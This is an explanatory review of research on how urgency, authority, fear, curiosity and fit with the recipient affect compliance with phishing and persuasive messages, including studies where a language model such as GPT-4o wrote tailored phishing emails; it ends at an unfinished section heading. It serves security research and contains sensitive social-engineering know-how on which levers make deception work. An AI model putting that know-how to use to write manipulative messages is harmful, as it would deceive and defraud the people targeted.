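# Testing urgency, authority, fear and curiosity in AI-written messages: what makes people comply

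## What the tests compare and how they count compliance

Researchers test psychological triggers by giving people differently worded messages and counting how many take the requested action. A trigger is an appeal meant to prompt action, such as a deadline, an order from a superior or a threat. Security researchers use these tests to study phishing, which is sending deceptive messages to get people to click, disclose information or pay. Much of the recent work uses messages written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text.

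Suppose an LLM writes two emails for the staff of a large company. Both ask the reader to follow a link and check some personal details. They share a pretext, the story that makes the request seem legitimate, which here is a routine update of staff records. One email sets a deadline, and the other hints at an unspecified change. A researcher sends each version to 1,000 randomly chosen employees, and 100 people click the link in the deadline email, compared with 40 in the other. Clicking counts here as compliance, which means doing what a message asks, whether or not one's beliefs change.

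The method also works outside fraud. A charity can count donations, a shop can count purchases, and a chatbot maker can count how many users stay in a conversation they were about to leave. Most of the numbers come from phishing, though, because many organisations send their own staff harmless simulated phishing messages and log every click.

### The four triggers

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university. Their definitions are a usable starting point. A message uses authority when it invokes hierarchy, official standing or institutional power to compel action. It uses urgency when it presses the reader to act quickly through deadlines, limited time or threats of loss. It uses curiosity when it draws on uncertainty, intrigue or novelty to prompt the reader to explore.

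Fear is not a separate category in that scheme, which counts threats of loss as urgency. Other researchers separate the two. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, a role-playing experiment from 2018, used one email for urgency and another for fear. Fear here means an appeal to harm the reader could suffer, such as losing money or access to an account, with or without a deadline. A message that threatens to close an account within two days therefore counts as urgency in one study and as fear, or both, in another. As a result, two papers can report different results for "urgency" even if each message had the same effect in both.

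Urgent wording in a message is also different from time pressure on the reader. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 participants to judge whether emails were genuine and put some of them under time pressure, and those who had to answer faster made more errors. The study doesn't show whether a deadline written into a message makes readers hurry. Testing that requires comparing messages with and without a deadline.

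### Who gets which message

Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a difference in clicks to the wording. If a manager decides who gets which email, the accountants may get one version and the engineers the other. Random assignment evens out such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure, to within a margin the researcher can calculate. The test also needs a comparison group. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes a propaganda experiment in which 47% of readers agreed with a claim after reading a human-written article for it, compared with about 24% of people who had read no article. The article therefore raised agreement by about 23 percentage points, half of what the 47% figure alone would suggest.

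Phishing studies often lack a control group. Sommestad and Karlzén (2019), in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, reviewed 48 papers and found that eight clearly described a control group, while nine more controlled for some variables. Researchers usually send everyone one message in one month and another message later, so a difference in responses could come from the timing instead of the message. Timing matters a good deal. Sommestad and Karlzén cite figures from Cofense, a company that runs phishing simulations, in which the success rate of an online-order email rose from 4.4% in one quarter of 2018 to 18.4% in the next.

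A field experiment tests people in their ordinary setting, usually without their knowing which message is the test. In the study behind *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The employees knew that the company might run occasional exercises, but they did not know about the study. This design captures real behaviour amid real distractions but reveals little about why people clicked. Spam filters can also block messages, and colleagues may warn each other. The company in this study had to cancel a planned email imitating its chief executive after it caused confusion, and a cancellation like this can remove an authority message from the data. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), researchers randomly divided employees into 30 groups so that talk within departments would be less likely to spoil the test. Over a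 year, they sent more than 13,000 emails and never sent the same template to one person twice.

Laboratory studies don't use participants' real inboxes, but they let the researcher confirm that each participant saw the message and ask for reasons immediately. In the 2018 role-playing experiment, participants took on an assigned character and read screenshots of five emails, one of them phishing. The instructions avoided the words "security" and "phishing", so participants did not know what to look for. But they had no account of their own to lose and no work waiting, so a laboratory result is stronger evidence of which of two messages works better than of how many people would fall for either outside the laboratory.

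In a disclosed survey, people know that the messages are simulated and say what they would do. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, chose this design to avoid sending workplaces deceptive emails that named real coworkers. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write eight phishing emails for each of 180 American workers, using details the workers had supplied. For each email, the worker picked one of four responses: open the link, investigate, delete or report. Workers chose to open the link in 36.9% of the ratings. This figure does not predict how often people would click in real life, and Francia and colleagues do not claim that it does. The survey can show how the same person's judgement changes between messages, and it collected about 700 written explanations of why a message was or was not convincing.

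Both that survey and many laboratory studies show each person several messages, sometimes all of them. Researchers can then compare each person's responses with one another, so differences between trusting and wary people don't distort the results and far fewer participants are needed. The drawback is that one message affects how people read the next. Someone who has just seen a threat and then an enticing offer can compare the two, may guess the purpose of the study, and grows more suspicious or more bored as it goes on. Shuffling the order spreads these effects evenly over the messages but does not remove them. Most LLM persuasion experiments in the 2024 survey avoid the problem by giving each participant only one kind of message.

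### Switching triggers on and off

A factorial design tests several triggers at once by including or omitting each one independently. Testing urgency and authority requires four versions of a message: one with neither, one with urgency alone, one with authority alone, and one with both. Testing four triggers requires 16 versions.

Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, ran the largest well-known factorial test. They added every combination of six influence techniques, including authority, to one baseline message, which gave 64 versions. Although each version reached only about 41 of the 2,624 students, the test of each technique used all of them. For authority, the researchers compared the roughly 1,300 students whose message contained it with the roughly 1,300 whose message did not, then regrouped the same students to test the next technique.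 Hydari and colleagues also describe a smaller factorial test with 474 students. It varied whether a message was pleasant or unpleasant, how arousing it was and how certain it sounded, after a pilot with 241 people had checked that readers perceived the intended differences.

The saving depends on the triggers not altering each other's effects. When they do, statisticians call it an interaction. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, warn that even small interactions can seriously bias the pooled comparison, and that factorial trials often have too few participants to detect them. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose 10% of people click on the plain message, 20% when it has urgency and 20% when it has authority. A message with both should get 30% if the effects add up, 40% if they multiply, and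 36% if the odds multiply. A result of 30% therefore shows no interaction on the first scale but a clear one on the other two, so a claim that two triggers "reinforce each other" means little unless the researcher names the scale.

### What counts as compliance

The outcomes can be roughly ranked. The lowest is a stated intention, such as choosing "open the link" in a survey. Next come opening the message, clicking the link, submitting a password and, at the top, paying. Sommestad and Karlzén rank the actions in phishing tests in a similar order, with clicking lowest, followed by opening an attachment, giving sensitive information, giving a password and running a program, but they have no category for payment. How well each outcome represents real harm is a separate question.

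Reporting the message to the security team is the protective outcome. A person can click, have second thoughts and then report, so Hydari and colleagues count "safe handling" separately, as a report without a click.

Compliance rates fall quickly as the action being counted becomes more serious. In the university logs, recipients opened 35.2% of messages in the campaigns that tracked opening. They clicked on 12.5% of all messages and submitted a password in 3.0% of cases where that was possible. They reported 5.6% of messages. Two studies of the same campaign can therefore give compliance rates that differ tenfold if one counts opens and the other counts submitted passwords.

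To interpret a click rate, readers also need to know its denominator. If a researcher sends 1,000 emails, 900 arrive, 300 people open them and 60 click, the click rate is 6% of messages sent, 6.7% of those delivered and 20% of those opened. If the trigger appears in the subject line, it also affects who opens the message, so the openers in two groups are no longer comparable even though the researcher assigned everyone at random. Counting everyone the researcher emailed keeps the comparison fair, though it includes people who never saw the message. Of the 48 papers in Sommestad and Karlzén's review, only ten fully checked whether the emails arrived and five whether anyone read them. Sommestad and Karlzén also mention a study that began with a genuine informational email. Only four in ten recipients clicked its link, and a phishing click rate of 20% looks higher when compared with that figure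 instead of 100%.

### Measuring the difference

In the invented comparison 10% of one group clicked and 4% of the other. There are three common ways to express the gap:

- The percentage-point difference is 10 − 4 = 6 points, or 60 more clicks per 1,000 messages.
- The ratio (also called relative risk) is 10 / 4 = 2.5.
- The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of people who click for each one who does not. The odds are 10/90 and 4/96, and dividing the first by the second gives about 2.7. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

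The odds ratio is close to the ratio when few people comply, but the two differ when many do, and readers who then treat the odds ratio as the ratio will overestimate the effect. The second and third rows below use an illustration from *What's the Risk*, a guide to these measures. The last row comes from a trial of subsidies for malaria tests, the example in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*.

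| Lower rate | Higher rate | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 45% | 90% | 45 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 51% | 73.8% | 22.8 | 1.45 | 2.7 |

"Twice as many people clicked" describes both the second row and the third. This is why the CONSORT reporting guidance for one type of medical trial recommends giving both an absolute and a relative measure. Relative effects tend to apply better to groups with a different starting rate, but on their own they exaggerate the effect when the outcome is rare.

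Different measures of the same effect can give very different figures. In the disclosed survey by Francia and colleagues, workers chose to open the link for 31.9% of the least tailored messages and 43.0% of the most tailored ones. The difference is 11 points and the ratio is about 1.35, but the odds ratio in the paper is 2.29. Part of the gap comes from using odds instead of percentages, as in the table. The rest arises because their statistical model estimates the change in odds for a given person, which is usually further from 1 than the odds ratio for the whole group (about 1.6 here). A reader with all these numbers can reconcile them, but Baki and Verma (2021), in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, found that 45 of 82 studies did not report enough to calculate an effect size, often because they left out group sizes or gave only a p-value.

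### Why four triggers take thousands of people

A difference of 6 points in one test could be partly luck. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, 95% of such ranges would contain the true difference. For two groups of *n* people with click rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ it is approximately

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ].

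If two groups of 1,000 people comply at rates of 4% and 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3.8 to 8.2 percentage points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for that difference, but its true size is uncertain because the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

Two triggers that both work will usually differ by less. Suppose one gets 10% and the other 12%. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the test will detect it four times out of five. The standard formula, which Walter and Belo set out, is

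*n* = [ 1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The answer is about 3,840 people per group, or 3,940 with a small correction that they recommend, so roughly 3,900. The squared difference at the bottom is what hurts: halving the gap between two messages about quadruples the number of people needed. Telling 5% from 10% takes only some 430 per group.

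Testing four triggers in separate groups therefore takes about 15,600 people, and adding a fifth group with a plain message brings the total to 19,500. These totals are optimistic because four triggers make six pairs, and each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The crudest correction, dividing the usual 5% error threshold by six, raises the requirement to about 5,900 people per group. A factorial design needs only about 7,800 people in total, or about 490 for each of the 16 combinations of triggers, if the triggers do not interact and the question is whether adding each one increases compliance. Ranking the triggers against one another requires more people.

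The median sample in Sommestad and Karlzén's review was 248 people, and only three of the 48 papers clearly used a power calculation to choose their sample size. If a study splits 248 people into two equal groups and the click rate in one is 10%, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 13 percentage points. A study of that size that finds no difference between urgency and authority therefore hasn't shown that they are equally effective.

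### When the story changes with the trigger

Large samples don't remove confounds, which recur throughout this research. A confound is a second difference between two test messages that could explain the result. It is hard to write two messages that differ only in their trigger. A message that uses authority must come from someone who has it, so the sender changes, while one that uses fear must include a threat, which changes the story and often the request too.

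In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) showed 12 people in Munich 25 simulated messages each and asked whether they would respond. The messages covered five psychological factors in five formats (two kinds of email, text message, phone call and pop-up window). Participants said yes to 40% of the greed messages, 26.7% of the fear messages, 23.3% of the curiosity messages and 13.3% of the authority messages. But each factor had its own story, so these rates may reflect the story as well as the factor. The greed message offered a discount at a large online shop, the fear message reported a problem with a payment account, and the authority message came from a company's finance chief and concerned a financial report. The participants had a median age of 22.5, and many may have been interested in discounts but not worked for a company with a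 finance chief. Omer and Pöhn suspect that the scenario, rather than authority, explains the poor result for authority in tailored emails, where the most common reason for refusing was lack of interest. The authority message also demanded an answer the same day, so it partly tested urgency. The comparison of formats is less affected by this problem because each factor's story stayed the same across all five, although with 12 people a single changed answer moves a rate by more than 8 percentage points.

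All 17 real campaigns that Hydari and colleagues coded combined at least two persuasive cues, and seven of the nine that used authority also used urgency. Data from these campaigns therefore cannot fully separate the effects of authority and urgency, however many thousands of people receive the messages.

An LLM may make matters worse, because it rewrites more than the researcher asks it to. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) used one to change how angry a text sounded, and cautioned that the rewriting might also have changed how toxic it was. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the model was free to choose the story, tone and sender of each email. Workers said they would open the link in 47.3% of emails where a named sender mentioned a real coworker, compared with 31.0% of emails from a department. But all 300 coworker emails belonged to the most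 heavily tailored level, so the coworker's name always came with other tailoring. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) that a simple comparison of texts is significantly biased when other features change along with the one being tested, and they propose a statistical adjustment that removes some of the error.

Better design helps more than adjusting the results afterwards, at least when researchers control the messages. Wright and colleagues kept a single story and added or removed a sentence. This holds the sender and the request fairly steady, but the result applies to only one story, and a sentence about authority may not fit it. Another approach is to write many stories and make a version of each with every trigger, which is easy with an LLM. Separate readers can then rate how urgent or frightening each version feels,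 to check that the intended trigger changed and little else did. If the LLM habitually pairs authority with the IT department and curiosity with a friendly colleague, the trigger will be confounded with the sender no matter how many versions it writes.

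## The case that urgency, authority, fear and curiosity drive compliance

People answer many requests by rule of thumb. Someone with fifty emails to get through does what the boss asks, deals with deadlines first and fixes small problems before they grow, usually without asking whether each message deserves it. These habits serve people well because most messages that appear to come from the boss are real. Researchers who think triggers drive compliance argue that a trigger, such as urgency or authority, sets off one of these rules, and the reader then acts before examining the request. If so, the same few triggers should raise compliance across very different stories.

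*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic experiment, in which someone asked people at a university photocopier for permission to go first. When that person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if given an empty reason (having to make copies). People seem to have followed a rule such as "if there is a reason, say yes" without checking the reason. With 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when told of the rush. People apparently began to think once agreeing meant a longer wait. If that pattern holds, a trigger should be better at getting people to click, which seems harmless, than at getting them to give up a password or make a payment.

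### Cialdini's principles

The psychologist Robert Cialdini drew up the best-known list of such rules after undercover research among salespeople. Security researchers have used it more than any other list. The wording below follows the definitions in *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019), which used them to analyse real phishing emails.

| Principle | Rule of thumb |
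|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Return favours |
| Consistency | Act in line with past decisions and commitments |
| Social proof | Do what most other people do |
| Authority | Obey people in positions of authority |
| Liking | Say yes to people you know, like or resemble |
| Scarcity | Value things more when they are in short supply |

Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, drew up seven principles that resemble Cialdini's. They based them on *The Real Hustle*, a BBC television series Wilson helped to make, which tried out hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people. Their "social compliance" is Cialdini's authority, their "herd" is his social proof, and their "time" is close to his scarcity. The other four are distraction, dishonesty, kindness, and "need and greed". The overlap suggests that salespeople and swindlers use many of the same techniques. It doesn't show how well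 any technique works, because neither list came from comparing the same request with and without it. Stajano and Wilson say themselves that their material began as a TV show, not a controlled experiment.

Of the four triggers, only authority and urgency have a clear place on Cialdini's list of persuasion principles. Authority is listed by name, and urgency is usually treated as scarcity. In a shop the scarce thing is the product, but in a phishing email it is often the time left to save an account. Fear and curiosity have no principles of their own, so the case for them depends on other work in psychology.

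*Does Security Attitude Really Predict Susceptibility to Persuasion Tactics in Social Engineering*, by Muhanad, Supti and colleagues, tested whether people who are more careful about security are less susceptible to persuasion. The researchers gave 652 adults in Britain and the Arab Gulf states 12 scenarios each, in which a member of a social media group asked for volunteers to install an app that collects personal data. Six scenarios used one of Cialdini's principles and six were neutral counterparts, so the difference between a person's answers to the two versions showed the principle's effect on that person. The researchers kept only people who recognised that installing the app was risky. Wherever attitude to security predicted susceptibility, people with the more careful attitude were slightly more susceptible. That fits the idea that persuasion works through rules people follow without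 much thought, but it could also be explained by overconfidence, as the researchers suggest. The study also measured only how likely participants said they were to install the app.

### Urgency and attention

Stajano and Wilson argue that people under time pressure switch to a way of deciding that involves less reasoning. They base this on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. A deadline gives the reader a reason to settle early. The experiment by Jones and colleagues supports the claim that haste leads to errors, but not the claim that a deadline in the text makes the reader hurry.

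Arun Vishwanath and colleagues studied urgent wording itself in *Why Do People Get Phished?* (2011). They asked 161 university students who had been targeted in a real phishing attack how likely they were to respond to the email. According to the University at Buffalo's *Off the Hook! Who Gets Phished and Why* (2011), most readers relied on simple cues in the email. Threats and warnings, which the researchers called urgency cues, made people process the message more, which left less attention for signs of deception. This differs slightly from the mechanism Stajano and Wilson describe, because the reader may be thinking hard, but about the threatened account rather than the sender's address.

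A second survey by an overlapping team supports the same conclusion. In *Research article phishing susceptibility*, Wang, Herath and colleagues questioned 321 members of a university community who had been targeted by spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipient). People who paid more attention to the email's emotional triggers said they were more likely to respond, while those who paid more attention to signs of deception said they were less likely to. Their total mental effort made no significant difference. If that is right, telling staff to "slow down and think" will help only if they also look for signs of deception.

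Neither survey shows how much a deadline adds. Each used a single phishing email, so the amount of urgency never varied, only how much of it people noticed or remembered. People inclined to respond may also pay more attention to the deadline, which would produce the same correlation. The model in the 2011 study explained close to half of the variation in susceptibility, but this is not strong evidence for urgency. Wang, Li and Rao, in *Coping Responses in Phishing Detection*, quote the paper as crediting at least half of the variation to habit, meaning the inattentive answering of emails that look relevant. Habit is a characteristic of the readers, so this result doesn't show how the same students would have responded to the email without its warning.

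### Authority and obedience

Stajano and Wilson write that society trains people not to question authority, and that swindlers exploit this training. In one scam they describe, a jeweller gratefully hands a necklace and cash to a fake policeman who says he needs them as evidence. Banks contribute to the training when their marketing departments send customers emails full of links, even though their security departments tell customers never to click on links in emails.

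The psychology of compliance with authority goes back to Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). An experimenter told each participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for making mistakes. The participants did not know that the shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Of 40 men, 26 (65%) continued to the highest level. The orders made a large difference, since only one in 40 went that far when Milgram later let participants choose the level themselves.

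An email conveys authority much more weakly than an experimenter in the room. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone in another of Milgram's variations, only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully. Two hospital studies resemble phishing more closely. Hofling and colleagues (1966), in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, had an unknown "doctor" phone nurses on duty and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 complied. A phone call can evidently be enough to make people comply, but knowing the subject and being able to ask a colleague can remove nearly all of its effect. Most office workers who receive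 a strange request from the finance chief can at least ask a colleague.

Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their own defences, tend to believe that appeals to authority work. In *The psychology of phishing*, Auer cites Milgram and, drawing on dozens of phishing attacks, reports that obedience and urgency succeed more often than curiosity. Auer's explanation is that people do what the boss asks because they don't want to make a fuss or cause a delay. This is a professional's impression, published without success rates, and authority failed to raise compliance in some controlled experiments.

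### Fear and the offer of a remedy

Health researchers have studied fear far more than security researchers have, because they want to know whether frightening people makes them stop smoking or get vaccinated. In the leading theories, people judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them, then whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. People who feel threatened tend to take the action if they believe it would work and that they could do it. Otherwise, they tend to manage their fear by denying the threat or ignoring the message.

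This theory fits phishing well. A health campaign has to ask for something difficult, such as giving up cigarettes, but a phishing email can invent both a danger and a solution that takes only one click.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples with 27,372 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals had an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour taken together, where *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread between individuals). This means the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. If willingness to comply follows a bell curve and people click when theirs passes a fixed threshold, an effect of this size would raise a click rate of 10% to about 16%. The effects were larger when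 the message told people what they could do about the threat and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting change. Phishing emails normally do both.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000), an earlier review of 65 studies and about 30,000 people, reported a higher average effect of *d* = 0.52. That figure averages the effects of all the beliefs in the theory, including people's confidence that they could carry out the advice, so it isn't an estimate of what a frightening message does.

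Applying these findings to phishing is a guess in any case. Most of the studies concern health messages from sources that people had no reason to distrust, whereas a threat in an email can itself make the reader suspicious. The one field test here that varied the threat does not support the theory. In *Individual processing of phishing emails*, Harrison, Svetieva and Vishwanath tested 194 people and found that wording the email as a threat or as a reward did not affect susceptibility. However, a sample of that size would miss a rise in susceptibility from 10% to 16% more often than not. The experiment also compared fear with another strong appeal rather than with a plain message, so fear and reward could both have worked.

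### Curiosity and the missing piece

The behavioral economist George Loewenstein proposed the standard account of curiosity in *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994). In his account, curiosity is the feeling of deprivation people get when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. They act to close the gap, as a hungry person looks for food.

The theory predicts that a little information should arouse more curiosity than none, because people have to know something before they can notice what is missing. This matters for the design of test messages. Loewenstein describes an experiment in which participants clicked on squares on a computer screen to see what was behind them. For some, each square hid a different animal. For others, the squares together hid a large picture of one animal. The second group uncovered more squares, because each click revealed part of the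 picture and made them more curious about the rest.

A vague email about a change that affects the reader follows the same pattern, with a link that appears to lead to the missing information. If Loewenstein is right, an email that hints at something specific should work better than one that is merely mysterious, and a hint about something the reader doesn't care about should have no effect. Curiosity would then depend on the recipient more than the other three triggers do. It also has the weakest quantitative support of the four. Loewenstein's paper is a review that proposes a theory and gives no overall effect size, and Auer ranks curiosity last among the three main components of phishing.

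### Evidence from the workplace

The largest supporting study, *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018), analysed nine simulated spear phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for authority and urgency cues and related the ratings to clicks. Authority cues made employees more likely to click. The study supports urgency less directly, although Hydari and colleagues cite it among their evidence that authority, urgency and financial appeals can all increase compliance, with effects that vary between groups and workplaces.

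The study recorded real clicks at work, but its large number of recipients helps less than it seems to, because it compared only nine emails. Suppose four of the nine used authority and five did not. There are 126 ways to pick four emails out of nine, so if authority made no difference, those four would get the four highest click rates by luck once in 126 times. That result would be decent evidence that authority matters. But there are 20 ways to pair an email that used authority with one that didn't, and if the email without it did better in just three of those pairs, luck would produce a result at least that favorable to authority about once in 18 times. Sending the emails to another 62,000 people would measure each click rate more precisely, but the comparison would still include only nine emails. The researchers also rated existing emails instead of adding authority to a fixed text, so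 other differences between the emails could have affected the click rates.

Hydari and colleagues analysed university logs that followed the same employees over time. Those who clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that the earlier click itself raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The effect was larger when the two emails used similar persuasive cues, which supports the view that wording affects compliance, although emails with similar cues may also have told similar stories.

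### Do attackers know what works?

A common argument, which doesn't draw on experiments, is that authority must work because real phishing relies heavily on it. This argument goes back largely to *Analysing Persuasion Principles in Phishing Emails* (Akbar, 2014), a thesis that examined 207 phishing emails. Muhanad and colleagues report that 96.1% of those emails used authority and 41.1% used scarcity.

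Those percentages show what attackers send, and at most what they believe works. If 96% of phishing emails use authority and 96% of victims fell for an email that used it, authority gave the attackers no advantage. Showing an advantage would require comparing the success rates of emails with and without authority, and Akbar's collection contained only about eight without it. Authority is also hard to avoid in phishing. An email that pretends to come from a bank uses the bank's authority whether or not its writer thought about persuasion, and genuine emails from banks do the same.

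Studies disagree on how common authority is, and the answer seems to depend a good deal on who is counting and what they count as authority. Van der Heijden and Allodi's automated scoring of some 81,000 emails that customers had reported to a large European financial organisation gave the typical email in the first half of 2018 a score of 40 for scarcity and 5 for authority. They also mention a similar analysis in which liking came first, well ahead of scarcity and authority. *The persuasive phish* (2016) describes the findings on this question as conflicting.

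Defenders of the argument reasonably reply that attackers see their own results. A gang that sends thousands of emails a day finds out which ones bring in passwords and money, and can drop the rest. In one respect its information is better than a researcher's, since it observes real losses rather than clicks in a drill. Over the years, this selection ought to favour triggers that work.

It is unclear how strongly attackers' experience selects for the most effective triggers. *Examinations of Email Fraud Susceptibility* points out that mass emails cost so little that a tiny response rate pays for them. A mediocre trigger can therefore survive for years. Attackers who copy a successful email learn that it works as a whole, but not which part made it work. If attackers do learn which triggers work, their recent emails weaken the case for authority. *Unmasking persuasion in phishing*, a 2025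 analysis of 200 phishing emails from a ten-year period, found that authority was prominent in subject lines but declining overall, while deception became more common. Readers may have grown wary of orders from strangers, or attackers may have found something that works better.

Supporting this argument requires data that link the cues in real attacks to their success. Van der Heijden and Allodi provided some by matching reported emails to visits to the fake websites. They concluded that the persuasive cues in an email could predict its clicks well enough to help a security team decide which attacks to deal with first. This finding, drawn from criminals' own messages, supports the view that triggers matter. But the matching produced click counts for only 39 email records, and the best-disguised emails may never have entered the collection because no customer recognised and reported them.

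The argument that attackers learn from feedback which messages work doesn't apply to an LLM that writes persuasive text by default. In *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), judges looked for Cialdini's principles in 517 answers from older models told to argue a position on topics such as the death penalty. They found social proof in 59% of the answers, authority in 45.6% and scarcity in 8.3%. The study didn't measure whether the answers persuaded anyone, and the models had no results from these messages to learn from, so their more frequent use of authority than scarcity isn't evidence that authority works better.

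## The case that fit with the recipient's situation matters more

An accounts clerk who gets an email about an unpaid invoice will probably open it, with or without a deadline, because handling invoices is the clerk's job. A chemist who gets the same email will wonder why it came. Researchers who think fit matters more than triggers start from cases like this. Fit is how well a pretext matches the recipient's work, expectations and circumstances. On this view, people comply when a request looks like something they expect or normally deal with. They don't need a trigger, and they don't examine the message closely because nothing seems odd.

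If this is right, the same trigger should get very different results in different stories. A trigger should add little to a message that doesn't fit the recipient's situation, and it may even expose the fraud. Someone who already wonders why they got the email can easily take a threat or a deadline as further evidence that it is fraudulent.

### Two emails to students

For *Got Phished?* (2017), Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent harmless phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. Some emails played on the fear of losing something, such as a course registration or help with tuition fees. Others offered a gain, such as an iPad or a gift card. Sommestad and Karlzén report that the course-registration email deceived 37% of its targets and a credit-card scam only 0.3%. The average across the 48 papers in their review was 21%.

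If the credit-card email also threatened a loss, as such scams usually do, then one threat of loss worked more than 100 times better than another. This is probably because a threat frightens only people who have the thing at stake and believe the sender could take it away. Nearly every student has a course registration, and universities do write to students about it. But many students may not have had a card with that company, and those who did had probably heard of credit-card scams.

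Ownership alone can't explain the gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a threat of loss deceives 40% of the people it applies to. The course registration email deceived 37% of students, so its threat would have to apply to about 93% of them, which is plausible. The credit card email deceived 0.3%, so its threat would have to apply to fewer than one student in a hundred, but surely more than that had a credit card. Most cardholders must have disbelieved the email or never seen it, perhaps because a spam filter caught it.

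The comparison is good evidence that the story matters. It is much weaker evidence of what the threat added, because an equally well-fitting email that only confirmed a registration would have given students little reason to click. Goel and colleagues concluded that susceptibility rose both when the message was adapted to the students and when it raised the prospect of losing or gaining something valuable.

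### A message from a friend

A message can fit the recipient's situation through its apparent sender as well as its story. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic et al., 2007) reports a 2005 experiment at Indiana University in which researchers collected students' friendships from public pages on social networks. They then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that seemed to come from a friend, with a link to a page that asked for their university password. A control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. Of the students who got the email from a friend, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of the control group. Jagatic and colleagues suspected that even the 16% was partly due to context, because the stranger seemed to belong to the same university.

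This comparison is cleaner than the one between course registration and credit cards, because only the sender changed. But the result could also support the case for triggers, since a friend's name appeals to liking, one of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. Among men, the attack succeeded with 68% when the friend was a woman and 53% when the friend was a man. Men had no obvious reason to expect the message more from a woman, so a wish to please may have played a part.

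Because of a programming error, the researchers also tested a message that made no sense. They had meant to send people an email that a friend had forwarded from a group of friends, but some people received one that appeared to come from themselves and was addressed to somebody else. It succeeded with 139 of 260 recipients (53%). That is a lower rate than for the ordinary message from a friend, as the fit view predicts, but more than three times the rate for the message from a stranger. The familiar names may have persuaded people despite the confusion, or people may have clicked to find out what was going on. The comparison is rough because these recipients had unusually many friends.

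### Missed calls and unpaid invoices

None of these students explained why they had complied, but staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did. From 2012 to 2016, NIST sent 15 simulated phishing emails to one unit of about 70 people. Click rates for the first 12 ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, and the security staff could not tell whether the training was working. The lowest rate was probably due to the email landing in spam folders, but the others were harder to explain.

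Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, surveyed both clickers and non-clickers after each of the last three emails. In one, a notice about a missed voice message, 8 of 69 people (11.6%) clicked. One clicker had missed a call earlier that day, and another had heard talk of a new phone system. Among those who didn't click, one had received no call, and others said their phone's voicemail light was off. Another email was about an unpaid invoice, and 15 of 73 people (20.5%) opened its attachment. The unit had recently had trouble over a real unpaid invoice, and several clickers who handled payments thought they had missed one. The third email was an order confirmation sent in December. Six of 66 people (9.1%) clicked, including some who were waiting for orders.

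Greene and colleagues concluded that people interpret everything else in an email based on their own work. Those whose work matched the story noticed reassuring features, such as the invoice sender's government address, and didn't check further. Non-clickers saw the same address, but several searched the staff directory for the sender and found nobody of that name. Clickers feared what would happen if they did nothing, such as a missed payment, while non-clickers feared viruses. One non-clicker listed "a sense of urgency" among the warning signs to look for, so a trigger could also make people suspicious of a message.

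The explanation is convincing, but it rests on a survey that only 22 clickers and 58 non-clickers answered across the three exercises. The clickers answered after learning that they had fallen for a test, so a missed call may have been a convenient excuse. We also don't know how many people had missed a call and ignored the email anyway, since only 13 of the 61 non-clickers replied after that exercise. Without that number, we can't calculate how much a missed call raised the chance of clicking.

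### Rating fit with the Phish Scale

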